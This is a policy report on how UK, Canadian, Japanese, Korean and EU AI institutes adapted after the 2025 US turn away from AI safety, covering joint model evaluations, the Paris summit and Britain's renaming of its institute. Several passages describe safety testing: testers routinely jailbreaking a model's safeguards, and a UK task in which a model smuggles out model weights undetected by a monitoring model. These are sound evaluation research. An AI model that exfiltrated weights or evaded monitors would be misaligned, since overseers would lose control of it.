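# How Allied Governments Adjusted Their AI Institutes After the 2025 US Policy Reversal

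## How the institutes were set up and what they relied on, 2023 to 2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Most have no power to regulate. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and by the end of 2024 Canada, Japan and South Korea had opened theirs. The European Union instead created the EU AI Office within the European Commission. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (models that can handle many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT) and represents the EU among the institutes. The United States also had an institute, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre).

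American companies made most of the frontier models (the most capable at the time) that the allied institutes wanted to test. When a new administration in Washington turned against the language of AI safety in early 2025, the allied governments had to decide what to call their institutes, what work to give them and how closely to align with the United States. They could stay close by matching US priorities and wording to keep US goodwill, or hedge by keeping US ties while building ties with the EU and other countries, so that losing American favour would do less harm. How much protection either course offered depended on the institutes' original design.

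### One evaluation, from offer to publication

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In autumn 2024 the UK institute and the US centre jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and published their methods in some detail.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reports that, ahead of a summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to let the UK institute test their latest models before release (early access). On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding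 AI Safety Research*.

Anthropic then gave both bodies temporary access to the unreleased model. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two were then known, described how they used it. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted prompts and software environments, ran the full set of tests, and corrected a few late bugs while reviewing and writing up the results. The trial runs matter because a poorly written prompt can hide an ability, and government testers most want to find hidden abilities.

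In much of the testing, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions toward a goal. The evaluators' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, which the software turned into a command and ran in an isolated virtual environment. The software added the output to the record and repeated these steps until the agent reached the goal or ran out of time. Where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the institutes counted a task as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeded, since a real user could also keep trying.

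The US centre and the UK institute ran separate tests in four domains, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the main results. The US centre tested hacking skills with 40 public challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model, a gap of one challenge. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The model solved 36% of those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, against 29% for the best comparison model. Private challenges have an advantage because a developer can train a model on public ones, deliberately or not. The US centre also tested how well the model could improve other machine-learning models. It scored 57% on average, against 48% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 100% represented the best improvement by humans.

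In the US institute's biology tests, the model mostly fell well short of human experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology results. Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and both routinely got past them.

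The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and they published on 19 November. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges the joint test. The institutes had no say over the release, and they warned readers in a disclaimer not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release. NIST's summary does not describe any change Anthropic made in response, so an outsider cannot tell whether the test changed the model.

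### Bletchley, Seoul and San Francisco

Before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, no government had an institute to test new AI models for safety. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak said that until then only the companies that built new models had tested them for safety. He set up the UK institute in response. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

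The UK Government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three functions for the new body: evaluating advanced models, driving basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. The institute would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. A few months later, the British technology trade body techUK (2024) quoted the institute's description of its role as a "supplementary layer of oversight".

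At Bletchley ten countries and the EU also agreed a statement on testing with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China did not sign. Only one of the companies, Mistral AI of France, had neither an American base nor an American owner. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* describes the deal as legally non-binding, which fits the wording in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), where governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing. In a provision that had consequences later, governments accepted a growing role in seeing that frontier models developed within their own countries underwent outside testing. They also planned to share the outcomes, where they could do so safely and appropriately, with countries where the model would be in use. Other governments kept the right to protect their own citizens,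 but most frontier models were developed in the United States, so the scheme gave Washington the leading role from the start.

At the next summit, in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU adopted a statement of intent on 21 May 2024, which the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) reproduces. They declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network and listed steps that it "may include", such as exchanging information about models and building evaluations together. The statement was an annex to the broader Seoul Declaration, also available from the UK Government. In the declaration, the participants backed safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions "including supervisory bodies", which could cover an enforcer like the EU AI Office.

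The Network itself began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name it kept until December 2025. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, did not join, and Kenya was new. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

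- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, possibly with joint exercises;
- shared approaches to guidance, for example on how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, meaning the sharing of information and tools with countries at every level of development.

Each of the four includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members did not promise to give one another access to models, and could hardly have done so, because companies owned the models.

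### The five bodies at the end of 2024

The members differed a good deal in what they could do. South Korea joined the Network six days before its institute formally opened, and Canada's institute had existed for nine days when the Network launched.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Main task | Activity by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (November 2023) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute; government planned one | Evaluating frontier models | Tested models itself, funded outside research, coordinated internationally; no enforcement |
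| Canadian institute (November 2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal ministry | No statute | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Starting to fund and carry out research, with the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council; no enforcement |
| Japanese institute (February 2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | No statute of its own | Guidance on evaluation and safety | Coordinated ministries and published guides to testing; no enforcement |
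| South Korean institute (November 2024) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory under the science ministry | Parliament passed an AI law in December 2024 that provides for an institute; not yet in force | Evaluation and research | Newly open, with testing and research still to build up; no enforcement |
| EU AI Office (early 2024) | European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Coordinated and prepared rules; enforcement still to come |

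The UK institute had by far the longest testing record of the five. By its first anniversary it had evaluated 16 models, according to its own *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its methods went beyond question-and-answer tests. The UK Government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes studies of "human uplift", which measure how much more a model helps a person carry out a harmful task than existing tools such as internet search do.

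The EU AI Office had the strongest legal powers of the five because the AI Act backed it, but at the end of 2024 it could not yet use those powers. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, which includes demanding access to a model to evaluate it, from August 2026. The office also had a partnership with the US centre, which Brussels and Washington announced at a trade and technology meeting in April 2024. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that the two were to build evaluation tools together.

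### Money from home, models from abroad

Each institute relied on money from its own government. The sums varied widely. The UK Government claimed in 2023 to be investing more in the safety of advanced AI than any other nation. No statute fixed the UK institute's existence, name or budget. Ministers had created it by announcement and could redirect it the same way. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, suggested that industry fees or levies might have to pay for proper oversight, as they do in pharmaceuticals and finance. The UK adopted no such levy that year.

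The models came from companies, mostly American ones, and no ministry in London, Ottawa, Tokyo or Seoul could compel access to them, so the institutes relied on voluntary agreements. The US memoranda of August 2024 were also voluntary, and Jackson (2024) calls them non-legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Under such agreements, the developer decides whether to give access to each new model, for how long and in what form. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, access was usually through an API, which let testers send prompts to a model on the company's own computers but not see its training data.

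An institute can therefore lose access overnight. It holds no copy of the model, so the developer can close the connection or not offer access to the next model. The developer faces no penalty, and no court can order it to restore access. The institute can still test the model as a customer once it is on sale, but it will have missed the weeks before release, when a finding could still lead the developer to strengthen a safeguard before the public uses the model.

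Developers also benefit from the arrangement. The UK Government argued in the founding paper that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon has few other places to ask. It can also cite the testing publicly, as Anthropic did.

Within six months, there was disagreement over whether that was enough of an incentive. Citing press reports, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four leading developers had failed to give the UK institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. A committee of MPs responded to the same reports in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee wrote that this, if true, would undermine the UK institute's mission,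 and it asked the government to name any developer that had refused. Computer Weekly put the question to the department and got no reply. The UK institute's later count of 16 models does not show how many it tested before release, because it also tested models that were already public and did not break the figure down.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute power to compel access and block unsafe releases, with access to models as a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. It considered evaluation without such powers meaningless. That goes too far, because Anthropic learned from the Claude test five months later, before release, that its safeguards gave way to known attacks. The narrower point about access is stronger, since Anthropic's cooperation in October was as voluntary as the refusals reported in May. It is harder to judge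 whether compulsion would have worked for Britain, because a developer could have withheld a product from a mid-sized market rather than submit.

The UK institute wrote in November 2024 that a statutory footing was planned, and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government promised in January 2025 to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In October 2025, however, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan still described the testing as a "voluntary collaboration" in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then access had lapsed in at least one prominent case. Google DeepMind gave the institute no early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, according to TIME's reporting, as relayed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety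 Pledge*. The company replied that it had shared the model with the institute, but it may have done so after release.

Britain's other route to the models was its partnership with the United States. The UK Government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum of understanding that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a company's contract with one institute could prevent it from sharing the company's material with the other. By October the institutes had gone beyond these plans and were testing an unreleased model together. Under the August agreements, the US centre also planned to work closely with the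 UK institute on its feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The American side of this arrangement also had no statutory basis. NIST presented the evaluations as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to his administration, which left office on 20 January 2025.

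## Washington's turn and the Paris declaration, January to February 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), formally Executive Order 14148, cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th on the list. In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI. He also told two of his policy directors to review everything the government had done under the cancelled orders.

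The replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed on 23 January (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. His advisers had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan. Meanwhile, they had to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

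Trump later gave conflicting accounts of which order revoked Biden's. In his letter of 17 March to the Speaker of the House, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), he attributed the revocation to the order of 20 January. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order of December 2025, he attributed it to the order of 23 January. The letter is correct, because the order of 23 January already refers to Biden's as revoked.

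The review mattered more to the institutes than the revocation did. Neither order named the US AI Safety Institute or ended its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the tests it shared with the UK institute were partly based on Biden's order, so the review probably covered them. If so, the reviewers were to judge them against a policy statement that does not mention safety.

### Vance in Paris

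Allied leaders heard the new policy in person on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. France and India co-chaired the summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and France had moved the series away from safety before any American spoke. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a shift toward investment and adoption. Attendance grew from 100 at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published after the summit by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, reports that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

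Vice President JD Vance went further. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the audience, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His subject was "AI opportunity". He made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
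- American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make American workers more productive, and the administration would not treat it as a technology that replaces them.

Part of his case against regulation was that the people demanding the strictest rules were very often those who already led the market. He said governments should therefore ask whether a safety rule served the public or the incumbent. In his account, the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and some firms had blocked European users. He also attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation".

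Vance then invited other countries to follow the American model if it made sense for them. He said the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, which America "cannot and will not accept". He mostly dismissed safety concerns, saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which he thought depended on reliable power plants and chip factories.

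None of Vance's four points concerned the institutes' testing, and his warning applied to some of them more than others. The EU AI Office was the most exposed because it alone had binding rules to enforce on American companies. Britain was less exposed, through its promised consultation on rules of its own. The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, judged that Vance was clearly aiming at the EU but that ministers in London would also note the implications. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that welcomed the speech, also treats it as a rejection of European-style regulation.

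Vance also warned allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology. He did not name China, which signed the summit's declaration that day. He left after speaking and missed the next speech, by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that he met her and President Macron separately.

### What the declaration contains

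The Élysée, the French president's office, published the Paris declaration on 11 February as the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has six numbered paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The signatories affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance.

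The Paris declaration contains few actions. Nine countries had launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Elsewhere, they mostly "recognize", "underline" or "commend". The EU treated the text as a non-binding instrument.

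Safety gets very little space in the declaration. The word appears four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. "Safe" and "secure" appear twice each, always in a string of adjectives, and "security" does not appear at all. In the fifth paragraph, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies and governments had made there, but did not renew or extend them. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. They did not mention testing frontier models or the safety institutes, although the Network had started work less than three months before.

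The declaration's passage on governance grew vaguer in the last days of drafting. On 7 February, officials in Brussels circulated a version to the member states, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It said the participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they only took note of discussions in international forums. Neither version shows who wanted the change, but the change is relevant to the British complaint about governance.

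### Sixty signatories or sixty-one

Reports of the number of signatories range from 60 to 64. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists 58 states, including the Vatican and all 27 EU members, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60.

The Élysée's first list is longer, at 73 lines, because it includes organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD, and private bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face. States take up 58 of the lines, but Estonia appears twice, so the list contains 57 states. The Canadian copy omits the duplicate and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 states.

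Several news reports are consistent with a total of 60 signatories, though they group them differently. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* counts 57 countries "as well as" the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) includes the Vatican among the countries, giving 58 plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

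The figure of 61 seems to come from the Élysée. The Algerian broadcaster AL24 News attributes it to a palace statement in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), while CSIS applies the same number to "countries and regional blocs" together. Climate Action counts 61 countries plus the two unions, for a total of 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Late additions may explain some of the differences, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports the Élysée as saying that more countries could still sign. But neither list names as many as 61 states, so 60 is the better count.

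### Two refusals

The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS relays reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reported objections fit the January orders, in which Trump condemned diversity and climate policies and called for AI free of "engineered social agendas". The word "regulation" does not appear in the declaration, and the laws Vance attacked in his speech were European ones already in force, though commentators often cite the speech as evidence that Washington also objected to regulation in the declaration. The closest the text came to regulation was supporting international governance, including a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the United Nations.

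Britain did give reasons for not signing. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a spokesman for the prime minister said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Both criticisms are fair. The footnote on civil uses does not justify omitting national security, because the UK institute tested civilian models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks.

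CSIS calls the two countries' reasons "very different", and the Law Gazette thought them apparently contrary. The governments' own accounts support this. Washington reportedly objected to content in the text, while London thought the text didn't include enough of what it wanted.

### Whether Britain was following Washington

Before the summit closed, press reports were already suggesting that Britain had followed the United States in not signing the declaration. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025), published in the early afternoon of 11 February, mentions earlier reports that Britain would not sign after the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. A spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US." Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, drawing on the Guardian, quotes the prime minister's spokesperson as "not aware of the US reasons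 or position". The next morning a minister, Alex Norris, denied on Sky News that Britain had simply followed the United States, as LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports.

The denials are weak evidence, since a government that had followed Washington would have issued them too. It is also hard to believe that the British government knew nothing of the American position, since newspapers had already printed an outline of it and Vance had spoken that morning.

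The agreements Britain signed in Paris are better evidence of whether it was copying Washington. The government said it had joined agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity there. Washington reportedly disliked environmental language, so a government intent on copying the Americans would have had reason to avoid a sustainability agreement. That agreement may have been the coalition described in the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), which ten countries joined. But smaller agreements attract less notice, and signing them was less likely to annoy Washington than putting the prime minister's name to the leaders' declaration.

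A RUSI commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, whose views are not RUSI's own, offers a more flattering reading. They thought Britain's refusal, together with its continued spending on the UK institute and on research, could show a wish to defend the Bletchley legacy and make safety expertise a competitive advantage. They also imagined Britain and the EU forming a joint bloc on AI risk. Others at the summit had objected to the declaration on grounds close to Britain's. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A country could therefore have refused to sign out of concern for safety. The weak point in Campos and Touzet's reading is that Britain declined to join signatories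 who had expressly commended Bletchley.

The sceptics' best evidence is that ministers never said publicly which words they objected to. On the day of the refusal, the minister responsible for AI told Figueiredo and Hersey only that there were parts Britain "didn't quite agree with". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found the disagreement "difficult to pinpoint". Two weeks later the science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated the two criticisms in a written answer and stressed how closely Britain had worked with France. On 29 April Baroness Kramer asked him in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. In the exchange, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), he offered to write to her with the details and moved on to the merits of the UK institute. When another peer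 raised the refusal in July, Twycross (2025), a culture minister, replied in a letter with much the same sentences as in February and again did not identify a passage.

Britain also had an interest in staying out. The BBC noted that Trump was about to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and that London was trying to stay on good terms with him while drawing closer to the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain was damaging its standing on AI safety.

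The American refusal probably turned a mild British objection into a decision not to sign, which is a weaker charge than the sceptics made. Britain had its own objections, which conflicted with Washington's, but it said it agreed with "much of" the declaration, and governments often sign vague, non-binding statements. Once the Americans had refused, signing would have set Britain apart from them at an awkward moment, while refusing irritated the French somewhat. This is an inference from timing and interest, and it does not show that Washington asked for anything. Three days after declining to sign, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which is equally consistent with a real concern for national security and a wish to please Washington.

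### The allies that signed

Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU signed the Paris declaration. Canada's prime minister published the full text on his government's website the same day. Neither list of signatories includes a reservation or comment from Canada, Japan or South Korea.

The EU had decided to endorse the declaration before Vance arrived, so its signature was not a response to his speech. On 5 February the member states began a written vote on authorising the Commission to endorse the declaration (Council of the European Union, *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Voting closed on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025).

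In a speech that was hardly defiant, von der Leyen told the summit that its focus on action was "exactly what we need right now" and said leadership in AI was still up for grabs. She announced €50 billion through a new Commission initiative, InvestAI, to add to €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. According to Hallam, she also said that the EU planned to cut bureaucratic hurdles. Macron also favoured less red tape but insisted that people would reject AI they could not trust. CSIS found it odd that Brussels and Washington seemed so far apart when both were talking about optimism and growth.

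Eight of the Network's ten members signed the declaration. The United States and Britain, whose institutes had jointly tested Claude three months earlier, did not. For the other members, signing is weak evidence of hedging, since the text bound them to almost nothing and Vance had threatened only governments that regulated American companies. Signing also had no effect on access to American models, which now depended partly on how much of the US institute would survive the administration's review.

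## Britain renames its institute, February to July 2025

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

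Kyle insisted that little was changing, though his accounts varied. In the press release he promised in a single sentence that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". He told ITN, in a report by Brooksl, that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

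The speech was more detailed than the press release. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that in 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that attackers could get past the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. He reassured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access". He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, and said Britain would share the results with allies but not discuss them publicly. He named no country as a target, but he opened with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly the technology could move.

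### The mandate before and after

In the 2023 founding paper, the UK Government gave the institute four priorities for evaluation: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The government also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". The renamed AI Security Institute set out its new programme in *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. The table compares the founding paper with Kyle's announcements and this agenda.

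| Subject | November 2023 | February to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | A priority | Still a priority, with the defence laboratory as a partner |
| Other crime | No separate heading | A criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Safeguards | A priority | Still a priority |
| Loss of control | A priority | Still a priority, as "autonomous systems" |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of the work on society | A separate subject, "human influence" |
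| Other effects on society | Privacy, psychological harm, trust in institutions | "Societal resilience": overreliance on AI, jobs, markets, infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the work on society | Outside the institute's focus |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the priorities | Outside the institute's focus |
| Power over releases | None | None |

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. It would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for that purpose.

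The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, may have been less new than it sounded in Munich, where Kyle presented it as something the institute would now do. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that scientists from the two bodies were already working closely together on "dual-use" scientific ability, which can serve ordinary research or the making of weapons.

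In the same letter, Kyle explained who would deal with bias by pointing to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and to his department's work on AI assurance, which concerns the safe adoption of AI across the economy. Both may be useful, but as Kyle described them, neither would have government testers measure bias in frontier models, the work the founding paper had promised.

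The institute had done some of that work. In early 2024 the UK Government published a study in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then varied their sex or their parents' occupations. A language model, playing a friend, recommended a career for each teenager. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. The researchers chose careers because they affect earnings, so the bias would have a measurable cost to the user.

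Freedom of speech, by contrast, had never been one of the institute's evaluation priorities. The nearest subjects in the founding paper were large-scale disinformation and the effects of AI on democracy. Kyle therefore gave up almost nothing by ruling out work on free speech, and after Vance's remarks in Paris on censorship, the disclaimer was most likely aimed at an American audience.

### What the institute did next

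The institute's publications and grants show which subjects it kept working on. They are an imperfect test of Kyle's claim that the work would not change, because the institute keeps some of its methods and aims confidential.

In Munich, Kyle listed loss of control among the things the institute's scientists were studying and said it would be "catastrophic". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, had reported in Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the danger of AI escaping human control. The article went online before Kyle spoke, on the evening of 13 February, American time. Its inference was reasonable because the government's press release had left the subject out.

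The record supports Kyle on this point. The AI Security Institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes one from 11 March 2025 on technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. Another, from 11 April, covers a paper on AI control, the study of measures that limit the damage a system could do even if it worked against its operators. The institute also built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) while completing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. In November 2025 the institute described tests for misaligned behaviour on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so at least one American company was still giving it early access.

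Research on persuasion grew. The institute's human influence team runs experiments with volunteers, including a game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting. The other player may be lying, and a chatbot can take either role. In September 2025 the institute published a study of how people use chatbots for political information, and in December it published a paper on AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. The paper had more than 76,000 participants, according to Adam Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, in *Our 2025 year in review*. The institute studied political persuasion even though the subject is close to misinformation, on which Vance had attacked European regulators.

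Meyer also overstated the change in reporting that the institute was no longer watching risks to society. On 3 April the institute announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety, meaning the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. It had invited applications in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per grant, so this was an earlier commitment that it kept after changing its name. The research agenda then added societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025". Staff would track how businesses and individuals used AI and look for large-scale dangers, such as unstable markets when many AI agents interact. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raised productivity on common workplace tasks, which it had run with a new government unit on the future of work.

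The mandate did narrow on bias. None of the institute's posts from the renaming to October 2026 has bias or discrimination as its stated subject. The agenda still included research on people who ask AI for career advice, but the aim was now to find out whether the advice helped or harmed their wellbeing. The change was smaller in practice than on paper, since the list of posts also has none on bias between the study of February 2024 and the renaming a year later. In its anniversary review of November 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute still counted "the impacts on society" among its tests, but said it particularly focused on the gravest risks. The institute seems to have been moving away from bias before Kyle ruled it out.

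The work on crime was new. The team assembled requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, put them to a range of models in many wordings, and used another model to grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these early tests covered only text and single exchanges. In March 2025 it also launched a Challenge Fund for research into preventing misuse (techUK, 2025). Beaumont's summary of the year, that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", fits the evidence better than "won't change".

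### The Alignment Project

The strongest evidence that Britain had not abandoned safety was the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight as they become more capable, and has little to do with crime or hostile states. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that highly capable systems with the wrong aims "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

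Researchers could apply to the project for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would also put venture capital into companies working on alignment. The credits mattered because many experiments on large models cost more than a university can pay.

The partners included the Canadian institute, its research partner CIFAR, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The others were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and the private funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the partnership as a way of making powerful systems reliable "here at home and around the world".

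The list DSIT published included neither a US government body nor the EU AI Office. Britain's government partner was Canada, while much of the private support came from American companies and philanthropies. The partnership was a small hedge that gave the British institute an ally in safety research independent of Washington, but the Canadian institute could not provide access to unreleased American models, which Britain needed most from abroad.

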